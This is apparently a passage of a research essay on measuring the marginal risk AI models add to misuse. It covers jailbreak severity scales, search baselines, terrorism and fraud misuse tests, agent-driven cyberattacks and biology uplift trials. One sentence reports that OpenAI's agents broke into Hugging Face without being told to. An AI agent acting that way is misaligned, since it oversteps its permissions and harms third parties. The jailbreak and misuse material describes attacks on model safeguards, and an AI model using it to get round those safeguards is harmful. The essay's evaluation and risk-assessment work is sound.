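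Anthropic was probably right about the tasks in the report, but those tasks were easy. A task that weak and strong models can both complete doesn't show how much more the strong one could do. Anthropic describes Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The government had reason to ask whether the same jailbreak would work on harder targets, where the difference between models might be large. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. A more convincing test would use the jailbreak on flaws that the weaker models failed to find.

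The comparison also didn't address the government's complaint about who had received Mythos. Those users had the less restricted version and needed no jailbreak, so it didn't matter in their case that Kimi K2.7 could match Fable 5 on a few simple flaws. The relevant comparison would have been between Mythos and the best model a Chinese company could otherwise use.

Stanciuc (2026) confirms in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that the Commerce Department ended the restrictions. Anthropic says that by then government researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If officials also compared Fable 5 with other models, they don't appear to have published the result.

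### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

Part of the trouble in June was that developers and officials had no common scale for jailbreaks. On June 30 Anthropic proposed one that it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It has four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools. The score is low if widely available tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same, and high if even experts could work much faster.
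- Breadth is the number of different harmful tasks that the same technique unlocks.
- Ease of weaponization is how little skilled work someone needs to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
- Discoverability is how easily someone can obtain the technique. It is low if finding it takes specialist knowledge, and high if it is already online.

Capability gain is the same concept as marginal risk, applied to a failure of safeguards instead of a release. Its definition also specifies the baseline as existing tools, including other AI models, which corresponds to the lowest of the three answers in the invented example.

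The other criteria correspond roughly to the rest of the formula. A broad jailbreak adds more kinds of attack to the sum. One that is easy to weaponize makes a person who tries more likely to succeed, and one that is easy to discover lets more people try. No criterion directly covers the harm from one success, although Anthropic's example of the most severe class includes actual damage to power grids or banks. Anthropic promises to start preliminary countermeasures for that class as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

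On these criteria, the Amazon jailbreak would probably have scored low for breadth and, if Anthropic's comparison is right, low for capability gain. It took several manual steps, so it wasn't especially easy to weaponize. Its discoverability would have risen sharply within days, as news outlets described the technique.

Anthropic followed the outline with a fuller draft, and SecurityBrief UK reports that its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, published version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework, which gives each jailbreak four scores, each from 0 to 3. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) compares the framework to the system that security specialists use to rate software flaws. The forum is taking comments until December 21.

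In the forum's version, capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling for the overall rating. This seems sensible, because a widely known jailbreak isn't severe if it unlocks only what people can get elsewhere, and one that gives a very large gain deserves attention even while few people know of it.

The baseline rises as models improve, so a jailbreak rated severe today may be rated minor a year later even if it is just as useful to an attacker. This suits a team deciding which of fifty reports to fix first, because fixing a jailbreak does little good once an open model gives the same help. But it would mislead a government tracking how dangerous AI has become, since scores could fall either because safeguards had improved or because dangerous abilities had become common.

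### What the comparison can miss

Critics of the marginal risk concept worry that people will treat missing evidence as evidence of low risk. Kapoor and colleagues warn against this when they grade other studies, but they come close to doing it themselves when they rate the risk from automated flaw-finding as low. They had found no evidence that criminals were using open models successfully. They also had other reasons for the rating, including the older tools that attackers and defenders already used. But criminals don't publish their results, so a lack of known cases is weak evidence of low risk.

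Small experiments have a similar problem. If 100 people attempt a task with a model and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If 10,000 people tried, a 3% success rate would mean about 300 successes.

On the other hand, nobody can prove that a model adds no risk, and a rule that demanded such proof would block every release. A researcher can deal with both problems by reporting the largest increase that the evidence doesn't exclude. The developer or regulator then decides whether that increase is tolerable. An upper limit of 300 more scam emails would probably be tolerable, but an upper limit of 300 more poisonings would not.

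Marginal risk is harder to assess for rare catastrophes. Suppose a model gives each of 10,000 people an extra one-in-a-million chance of causing a million deaths. Together, that adds about a 1% chance of a catastrophe, or 10,000 deaths on average, but no experiment could detect such a small change in success rates. The estimate is only as good as the evidence for the tiny probability, because anyone can invent a one-in-a-million chance, multiply it by a terrible outcome and get a number large enough to justify any restriction.

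Researchers can get some of that evidence by testing the stages of an attack separately. Suppose an attack has five stages, and a novice who reaches any stage has a 10% chance of completing it. The chance of completing all five is 1 in 100,000. If a model doubles the chance at every stage, the total rises 32 times, to about 1 in 3,000. An experiment could never measure the whole attack, but it can fairly easily detect a change from 10% to 20% in a single stage. However, if the model doesn't help with a stage that novices almost always fail, the total chance remains tiny.

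Testing in stages works only for threats that somebody has thought of. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which begins by naming a threat, doesn't cover unknown ones. They also limited it to deliberate misuse, so it would not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out without being told to.

A further objection is that marginal risk is only part of the decision, because the method doesn't weigh the risks of a release against its benefits or count what people lose if a developer holds a model back. The researchers who proposed the method also acknowledge this. Anyone who adds the benefits has to measure them against the same baseline as the harms.

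Suppose defenders stop 100 attacks a year with web search alone, 180 with the open models already released, and 185 with the new one. Compared with search, the release adds 85 stopped attacks and, from the earlier example, 20 successful ones. Compared with existing open models, it adds 5 stopped attacks and 2 successful ones. A supporter who mixes the baselines can claim 85 benefits against 2 harms, and an opponent can claim 20 harms against 5 benefits, but neither pair of figures describes a choice that anyone faces.

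The same rule applies to the June shutdown. Michael Semick, a technology entrepreneur in Seattle, told the Washington Post that losing Fable 5 would slow his business down but not stop it, because he could use other models. He lost only the difference in value between Fable 5 and the next best model. The professionals who signed the open letter wrote that Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" compared with others they used every day for defense. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers little, and defenders lost little while the models were unavailable. If Anthropic is right that Mythos 5 is better than any other model at finding vulnerabilities, defenders lost more, and the government had more reason to care who was using it.

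## What a model gives a misuser that a search engine does not

AI models got most of their knowledge from public text, so there is some truth in the common argument that they add little risk because anything dangerous they could explain is already on Google. But someone attempting a difficult task needs more than a document. A person restoring an old motorcycle, for example, has to find the repair manual, decide which of several conflicting forum posts to trust, combine the advice, adapt it to the parts available, work out why the engine still won't start, and do the work.

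### From finding a document to finishing the job

The table compares a search engine that only lists web pages with a capable model that is willing to answer.

| Step | Search engine | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a document | Fast, if the person knows what to search for | Helps mainly when the person doesn't know the right terms |
| Judging whether it is right | Shows several sources, which the person has to weigh | Gives one answer, which saves effort if right and misleads if wrong |
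| Combining sources | The person reads and compares them | Takes seconds |
| Adapting the result | Works if somebody has written about a similar case | Can allow for the person's own tools, budget and skills |
| Diagnosing a failure | Works if somebody had the same problem and posted the solution | Responds to a description or an error message |
| Carrying out the task | No help | Can do much of the work on a computer, but little in a workshop |

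Web search is already enough for people who need a particular fact or document and can tell whether it is right. Experts are often in that position, so a model may add little to what they can look up. Novices have more to gain from a model at the later steps, but they are less able to notice when it is wrong.

*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) reports an experiment on this problem. Participants compared products using either ordinary search or a model. On routine questions, they chose correctly about equally often with search (92.3%) and with the model (95.3%). On a question designed to be hard for the model, search users were right 93% of the time and model users only 47%. Most model users asked just once, and nobody who got a wrong answer asked the same thing again.

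Models have become much more accurate since 2023, so they mislead people less often. But a more reliable model gives people less reason to check its answers. Errors can be worse in practical work, where they may go unnoticed until something fails. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), for instance, reports that a model confused volunteers by inventing details about the equipment.

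People can also learn less from a model's summary than from their own reading. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* describes an experiment in which 1,104 people used either Google or ChatGPT to learn how to plant a vegetable garden so they could advise a friend. The researchers expected ChatGPT users to learn less deeply because they put less effort into assembling the information. Shallow knowledge makes it harder to fix problems, but a person who still has the model can ask it what to do next.

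That ability to ask again may be the most important difference for a misuser. When search fails, a person restoring a motorcycle can ask a mechanic, but someone planning a crime has to find an expert who will help and won't call the police. A model that answers follow-up questions partly replaces that expert, so comparing it only with a library of documents underestimates what it adds.

At least in hacking, carrying out the task is the step that has changed most. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 157 people at the research organization RAND. Half could use AI models from 2025, and half worked without AI. With access to a model, the share of participants who completed the easiest simulated attack was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among technically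 skilled participants. The differences were generally not statistically significant, and almost nobody in either group finished the harder attacks.

RAND researchers then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent that can run commands itself. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave it instructions that contained no meaningful security knowledge, and intervened only when a process got stuck. The trial had ended in January, and the follow-up used models available in April.

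The challenges had no active defenders, so real attacks would be harder. Still, the people in the trial got advice from a chatbot and had to act on it themselves, while the agent also did the work. A search engine can lead someone to a tutorial on any of these techniques, but that person still has to carry out the steps.

### Controls on search engines and models

A search company can remove a page from its results, though the page stays online. In *New research by ITSTIME fellows highlights role of search engines*, Lakomy and Fisher argue that search engines should be able to delist the channels terrorists use to communicate. They doubt this would defeat terrorist propaganda, but they expect it to reduce access, especially for people with few technical skills.

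Search companies also keep logs of people's searches, which police can demand through the courts. These logs mostly help once there is a suspect or a crime to investigate. A search engine generally doesn't refuse to list a public document because of what the user seems to be planning.

A closed model can refuse requests, and its developer can run classifiers, watch for suspicious patterns and ban accounts. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 and used what it learned to update its classifiers. It found that the techniques people asked about were the best sign of how dangerous those people were. It expects this sign to become less useful as more attackers build software around a model to link the stages of an attack automatically.

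A misuser who moves from a search engine to a well-guarded closed model may therefore face more scrutiny. The model offers more help, but its developer has more chances to notice what the person is doing.

None of these controls applies to a model that someone runs on their own machine after removing its refusals, and no company holds logs that the police could request. But the largest open models need more computing power than most people own, and a company that rents it out may keep records of its customers. Without an internet connection, a model is limited to information from its training, and if the user connects it to a search engine, the search company can log the queries.

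### The search baseline has moved

Search engines now write answers as well as listing pages, so comparing a model with Google often means comparing one model with another. Pew Research Center (2025) studied the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that people were less likely to click on a result when Google showed an AI summary, and very rarely clicked on the sources the summary cited.

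A later field experiment gives stronger evidence that the summaries cause this. ProMarket reports that researchers recruited more than 1,000 people in early 2026 to install a browser extension, one version of which removed Google's summaries. When a summary appeared, clicks on outside websites fell by 39.8%, and searches that ended without a click rose by 34.5%. Ordinary search can now do some of the combining of sources that a model does, but it also shares some of a model's weakness, because many people don't look at the pages behind the answer.

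If a person can get a tailored explanation from a search page, a separate chatbot adds less, and the claim that everything is already on Google is closer to true. But the search page is better than it was in 2021 partly because it contains an AI model, so the claim isn't evidence that AI as a whole has added nothing.

The change also complicates experiments. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, warns that AI in search engines can help the control group, which is supposed to work without a model. It suggests researchers may want to bar that group from certain search engines or websites. Even then, participants can go home and use a commercial chatbot. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts with experience of such experiments. The experts also described shifting baselines and users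 who get better at working with AI.

Researchers who compare a model with "search" should therefore specify at least four things:

- **AI answers on or off.** Switching them off shows what AI as a whole adds to a list of web pages, while leaving them on shows what the tested model adds to the search people use today.
- **The date.** Both search engines and models change within months, so a result from early 2025 may say little about either one now.
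- **The time allowed.** A model that saves ten hours can make a large difference in an afternoon and almost none over several months.
- **The users' skill.** This includes their knowledge of the subject and their experience with search engines and models.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of novices finish a task in two hours using search without AI answers, 20% using search with AI answers, and 30% using a separate model. The model triples the success rate compared with search without AI answers, but raises it by only half compared with search that includes them. If the novices had a month, the three figures might be 60%, 65% and 70%, and the model would look much less important. A claim that a model is "no better than search" therefore means little unless we know whether the search included AI answers and how much time people had.

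### Evidence on terrorism

Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) describes a test of how readily AI models help with terrorism. The London nonprofit graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, covering 26 of the roughly 150 kinds of misuse it had listed. Each test was a single question in English, with no follow-up or jailbreak.

About a third of the responses gave usable help beyond what a web search would easily find. Models fully refused 57% of the time, and another 15% of the time they opened with a refusal and then supplied the content. They complied with 17% of requests when the stated purpose was harmful, but with 42% of the same requests when the stated purpose was research. Two open models that third parties had altered to remove refusals complied with 89% and 100%.

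Tech Against Terrorism defines uplift as what a model provides beyond what a person could assemble from ordinary public sources. To help grade each answer, it says it used software to run equivalent web searches and gather what a competent person could find in a comparable time. By this measure, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond public sources.

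This is only a rough search baseline, because nobody tried to complete a task with search alone or with a model. The announcement also gives no score for the search results, so readers can't tell how much better the models' answers were. Summarizing the same public facts more clearly and supplying a missing piece of knowledge could both count as uplift, though they would matter very differently to an attacker.

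The overall figure of one third also depends on which models the testers chose. The two altered models that complied don't explain most of the result. If every model answered the same number of questions and all of those two models' answers counted as uplift, the other 25 would still average about 28%. But 23 of the 27 models were open, and an average across models doesn't represent what a typical user sees or what a determined attacker can get by choosing the most compliant model.

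Tech Against Terrorism calls its result a conservative floor because real users can rephrase a question or keep asking. That is reasonable if the result measures how often models comply. It is less certain that the result is a floor on how much they help, since a plotter who gets a good answer may still misunderstand it, fail at a later step or get caught.

The organization has also recorded over 30 real plots and attacks in which the people involved got practical help from AI, and it links them to more than 70 deaths. These cases show that attackers use models, but not how many attacks would have failed without them. GNET (2026), a research network that studies extremism and technology, reports that scholars disagree about whether AI meaningfully increases terrorist activity. It also notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic defines extremism in the recent safety documents it examined, which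 makes the companies' tests harder to compare.

### Evidence on fraud

Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute used a more detailed scale to study fraud. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, they tested 14 models on romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of company executives. They split each scenario into 12 successive prompts, covering the crime from planning to avoiding detection, and collected 20,088 graded responses.

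A second AI model graded each response from 1 to 6 on two scales developed with police and policy experts. The first, actionability, measured whether the response contained material a criminal could use. The second, information access, measured whether it improved on what a web search would provide. A 1 meant a refusal or no response, and a 2 for information access meant the response was about as good as basic search results.

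On actionability, 88.5% of responses scored 1 or 2, and on information access 67.5% did. The second figure includes refusals, so not all of those responses were as good as search. The remaining third or so did better than the search standard. About a quarter of all responses scored exactly 3, meaning they organized information more efficiently than manual research. Only 7.5% scored 4 or higher, by giving the detailed guidance that people usually find only in specialist communities.

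Mai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure what people could find with a search engine. They relied on experts' judgment of what would be easy to find. The AI grader also agreed less well with human graders on this scale than on actionability. The experts may have been right, but people who know where to look can underestimate how long a novice would take to find something.

When prompts in the study hid their criminal purpose, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 2.08 on actionability, and a version that could search the web scored 1.94. Their information scores were 2.66 and 2.38. Mai and colleagues couldn't tell whether search made the model less useful to criminals, because OpenAI may also have given the search version stronger safeguards. Testing this would require switching search on and off in the same model while keeping its safeguards the same.

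In these tests, whether a model refused mattered more than how capable it was. A small, altered version of Meta's open Llama 3.1 model had the highest actionability score, 3.26, ahead of several much more capable models. Of the responses from models without refusals, 22.5% scored 4 or higher on actionability, compared with 5.6% of all responses. This suggests that the knowledge needed for common frauds is widespread, and that a weak model can turn it into usable text if no safeguard stops it. The tests covered only text and used models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't show what current agents or cloned voices add.

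### Whether speed and scale count as added risk

Much of the model's advantage over search in the fraud study came from saving time. Recent attacks on computer systems give a good reason to count saved time as part of the risk a model adds, though some people would exclude it because the criminal learns nothing new.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on November 24, 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Attackers are using agent software designed for authorized security testing, together with "cheap, capable open models" or illegally resold access to other models. The NCSC stressed that none of the weaknesses they exploit are new, and that the tools the agents use give a typical attacker no new ability. But the agents are faster and search more exhaustively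 than people working without them, learn from failures at once, and cost little to run on a large scale.

Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the attacks concentrate on easy targets, such as systems with default or leaked passwords. An attacker could have learned about these weaknesses with a search engine years ago, but checking thousands of systems for them was tedious, which partly limited the damage.

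A hypothetical example shows how much that limit can matter. An attacker working by hand tries 20 companies a week and gets into 2% of them, or about one every two and a half weeks. An agent tries 2,000 a week and gets into only 0.5%, which is ten companies every week. The agent succeeds less often per attempt but causes 25 times as many break-ins. A test that graded its advice or its success on a single target would not detect the increase.

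The marginal-risk formula in the previous section has to count these extra victims, even though it uses the number of people who try rather than the number of attempts. A familiar crime that happens 25 times as often is a much larger problem for the public, even if the method is not new.

Speed doesn't always add harm, though. If a fraud ring can launder only a certain amount each month, finding victims faster may not increase what it steals. Easy targets can also run out or improve their defenses. The NCSC says good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen, and that the current agents are noisy and so easy to detect. Saving time matters less to someone planning a single attack, unless longer preparation would have made them give up or given the police time to find them.

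The NCSC's account is also weak evidence about open models, because it doesn't separate attacks that used them from attacks that used resold access to closed ones. The new agent software may explain part of the rise, and noisy attacks may be overrepresented among the ones people notice. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* provides better evidence that some attackers value open models. It reports that Russian attackers have adapted and retrained them for intelligence work.

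AI may do more than speed up old methods. It could help an attacker find flaws that nobody has yet discovered, which a search engine cannot do. Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* reports that governments and companies had recently rushed to install updates after AI helped find two critical flaws in a programming language used by 70% of websites. The NCSC's annual report in early November expected AI mainly to expand existing tactics. But on December 1, after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test built by the AI Security Institute, the NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. The test contained no deliberately planted flaw.

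## Biology experiments that compare models with internet search

To learn what people can do with a model, researchers have to compare people working with and without one, because graded answers show only what the model will write. They have made these comparisons most carefully in biology, where developers fear that a model could help an untrained person make a weapon.

### How the trials work

Researchers split volunteers into two groups and give everyone the same tasks. One group can use AI models and the internet, while the other, called the control arm, has only the internet. If researchers assign the volunteers at random, the groups should be about equally able, so a large difference in their results is probably due to the models.

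Careful researchers block both chatbots and AI search answers for the control group. Scorers should not know which group produced the work, because those who expect models to help may be more generous to the people who used one. Participants will still know which group they are in, and those without a chatbot may give up sooner if they know others have one.

Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so the experiments use harmless substitute tasks. Some trials use laboratory work that needs similar skills, while others use written plans or questions. Even when the result is clear, readers have to judge how much harder it would be to make a real weapon.

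### What a trial of a given size can detect

How many people a trial needs depends on the success rates it compares. Let *p*₀ be the success rate in the control arm and *p*₁ the rate with a model. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need roughly this many people in each group:

*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

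The table applies the formula to four cases in which a model doubles the success rate.

| Success with the internet alone | Success with a model | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 10% | 20% | 200 |
| 20% | 40% | 80 |

A trial with 80 people in each group can reliably detect a doubling in the success rate from 20% to 40%, but would usually miss one from 5% to 10%. Harder tasks are closer to a real attack, but they lower the success rate, which makes an effect more difficult to detect.

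A confidence interval gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, and its upper end is the largest increase the data don't rule out. Researchers can narrow the interval by counting partial progress or by having each person do many tasks. But people who make partial progress may not be able to finish the work, and a study of ten people is still a small sample even if each of them answers a hundred questions.

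### The studies of early 2024

The first well-known comparisons tested planning and involved no laboratory work. At RAND, small teams planned a fictional biological attack. Some had only the internet, and others also had one of two models. Experts then rated how workable the plans were. Teams with one model did slightly worse than the internet-only teams and teams with the other did slightly better, but neither difference was statistically significant. With so few teams, the experiment could have detected only a very large effect. The teams also used public versions of the models and had trouble with refusals.

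In OpenAI's study, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither increase was statistically significant.

These results are evidence that the models of 2023 didn't greatly improve people's ability to plan. People often cited them as evidence that models add nothing to search, but they support that claim less well, because the studies could easily have missed a small benefit and neither tested whether anyone could carry out a plan.

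### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of practical laboratory work that the nonprofit Active Site ran from June to August 2025. Earlier laboratory trials had ten or fewer participants, while this one had 153, mostly undergraduates from the Boston area. Half studied biological subjects, but nobody had more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory techniques.

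All participants took a four-hour course in using AI models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 to work with models and the internet, and 76 to work with the internet alone. The first group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 became available in the last weeks. The models ran without their safety classifiers.

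The participants worked alone for up to 39 sessions of four hours each. Their five tasks included measuring tiny volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. They got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their supplies from a list that included irrelevant items. Two couriers collected the finished samples and shuffled the two groups' samples together, so the staff who tested them couldn't tell who had used a model.

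Before the trial, the researchers had chosen one main measure of success, which was completing all three of the core tasks. Four people with models managed it, and so did five without. The table adds the rates for single tasks, most of them from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
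| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, though the difference in growing cells came close. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of those without, and that difference was significant. But the researchers made several such comparisons and didn't adjust for how many they made, so one of them could have been significant by chance.

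The group with AI models also got further than the control group, with more of its members reaching 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 wins in 22 independent comparisons, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that the group's success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times the control group's, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

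### How much the laboratory result rules out

On the main measure, the success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. They don't rule out an increase of about 7 percentage points.

The researchers expected 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the group with models to complete the core tasks, and about 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect that difference. But the tasks were much harder than they expected, and only 6.6% of the control arm completed them. At that rate, they estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have brought the rate with models to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, to about 17%.

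The trial is firmer evidence of how many novices succeed at all. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded, which puts the true rate between about 2% and 13%, far below what most experts had expected. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict the result. Their median forecast was that 12% would succeed with the internet and 27% with models. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%.

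The result only slightly changed the forecasters' estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether accidental or deliberate. They had put it at 0.3%, and the median fell to 0.2% among those who took a second survey after the trial.

Researchers who measure each stage of an attack separately and multiply the success rates can underestimate how many people would complete every stage. In this experiment, multiplying the rates for the three core tasks, as if success at each were independent, gives about 2% with models and 1% without. The actual rates of completing all three were 5% and 7%. Some of the gap arises because participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus. The rest probably arises because the same able people succeeded at several tasks.

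Hong and colleagues list several limits of their study. Participants worked in an equipped laboratory, so they didn't have to obtain materials or set one up. The tasks were separate and simpler than a complete project. Participants also chose which tasks to attempt, and some tasks opened only after success at others, which makes it hard to tell what caused the results on any single task. Active Site adds that the virus in the trial is generally easier to make than influenza. These limits suggest that even fewer novices would succeed at a real project in eight weeks, though a real attacker could take more than eight weeks.

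### Questions and programming

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that language models gave novices a large benefit on biology tasks done at a computer. The researchers, mostly at the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, studied 57 novices in two sets.

Ten people, mostly with degrees in subjects such as English, film and psychology, worked through 206 written questions over two months. They took turns working with and without models, so the researchers could compare each person's performance in both conditions. The other 47 participants had technical backgrounds and could program. They typically did one long task, either with or without models, and had up to 13 hours for the longest.

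The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Claude Opus 4 was added halfway through. Their safeguards were on. The control group used ordinary search with AI answers turned off.

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as the control group (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is a ratio of odds, not of the shares of right answers. Accuracy in the control group was about 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%, close to the reported figure of just over 17%. People with models therefore got about 3.4 times as many answers right.

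The next table shows four of the tests. The experts had the internet but no models.

| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| A programming task | 16.7% | 77.8% | – |
| A long virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% | – |

On the tests in the first two rows, the virologists had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while people with no training in biology had up to an hour and a half. This difference affects how to read the expert scores, which have attracted attention because the novices appear to do better. On a third test, of general laboratory methods in molecular biology, the experts scored 32.5% and the novices 25.3%.

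The scoring also magnifies the difference between the two groups of novices. On several tests, participants had to pick out every correct statement from a list of 4 to 10, with no partial credit. Random guessing would succeed between 0.1% and 6% of the time, depending on the length of the list, so the control arm's 5.1% on the virology test may not be far above chance. A participant who learns a little more can go from no credit to full credit. Models still helped when partial credit was given, so the benefit is real, but the ratio between the two groups' scores depends on the scoring rule.

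The long virology task was the exception, as models didn't help with it. The researchers had given every participant the scientific paper the task was based on. They suspect this removed most of the models' advantage, since participants no longer had to find the right source and only had to understand it. If so, much of the models' benefit on the other tasks came from helping people find and recognize the right information. However, this was only one task with about 15 people, and the researchers had accidentally left a required part out of the instructions.

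The study has other weaknesses. The ten people who answered the written questions alternated between conditions in a fixed rather than random order. They earned an hourly wage with no bonus for right answers, so they had little reason to cheat, but also little reason to persist without a model. Some found questions from two of the tests online. These problems probably don't explain the whole effect, because the results were consistent across most of the tests. But they make its exact size uncertain, and ten people are a small sample for estimating how much models would help novices in general.

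### Why the two results differ

The studies used similar models, and the laboratory group had weaker safeguards, which should have given it more help, so something else must explain the smaller benefit in the laboratory.

Most obviously, the answer to a written question is the finished product. A participant can copy it from a model without understanding it, and in the computer study, people with access to a model gave longer answers that resembled a model's style. In the laboratory, a participant with a good answer still has to carry out the procedure. Both groups there rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video shows how a skilled person does the work.

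*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) identifies a problem other than practical skill, which many readers thought the laboratory result had proved to be the main barrier. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and their colleagues at SecureBio and RAND went through participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They looked at the DNA task, where people have to plan on the computer before they start work at the bench.

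The original analysis counted 56 people with access to models as getting the materials right, and only 12 of them finished the task. But many of the others had ordered both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones, so fewer people failed because of the practical work than it had seemed. By the new count, only 29 people began their last attempt with a plan that could have worked. If the 12 successes came from those 29, the success rate at the bench was as high as 41%, compared with 21% on the old count.

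This recount shows that bad advice was part of the problem. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Practical skill may matter too, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed. Those who got the plan right may also have been the most able, in which case fewer than 41% of the others would have succeeded even with perfect advice.

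Novices also got less help from the models than they could have. In the computer study, models working alone often scored higher than people using them. On one set of laboratory questions, for example, the best model scored 60.5%, while novices with models scored 42.2%. In the laboratory trial, 40% of participants with models never uploaded a photograph, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model find the cause.

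*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) reports the same pattern in medicine. In its randomized study, models alone identified the condition in 94.9% of test cases. Members of the public using the same models identified relevant conditions in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. A model's high test score is therefore a poor guide to what an ordinary person will achieve with it.

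But among the participants with models, those who used them more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells in the laboratory. This may be because skill in asking questions matters more than the number asked, or because people who were struggling asked more.

The remaining cause is statistical power. The laboratory trial could not have detected a moderate benefit on its main measure, whereas the computer study collected many answers and found a large benefit. Models probably did help more with the computer tasks than with laboratory work, though, because the two studies' intervals barely overlap. The laboratory trial's interval for a typical task excludes benefits above about 2.6 times, and the lower end of the computer study's interval, converted from odds to success rates, is about 2.4 times.

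### How far the results apply to the models of late 2026

Both studies used models from mid-2025. Hindustan Times reports that the latest models, working alone, score 55–61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, about as well as teams of top virologists. Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and that they handle badly written questions better. That would matter a lot to novices, who often don't know what information a model needs.

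The recount allows a rough estimate of how much better advice would help. Sixty people with models ordered materials for the DNA task. If better advice had given all 60 a workable plan and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the group would have finished, or 32% instead of 16%. This estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that the people with bad plans were as good at lab work as the others, and it covers only one of the three core tasks. But it suggests that better advice could make a large difference even if nobody's practical skill improved.

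Models have also become better at some practical lab work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks in which a model interprets raw results from routine experiments. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but that models still fall short in some areas. The tasks test models, not the people using them, so the medical study is a reason to interpret the results cautiously.

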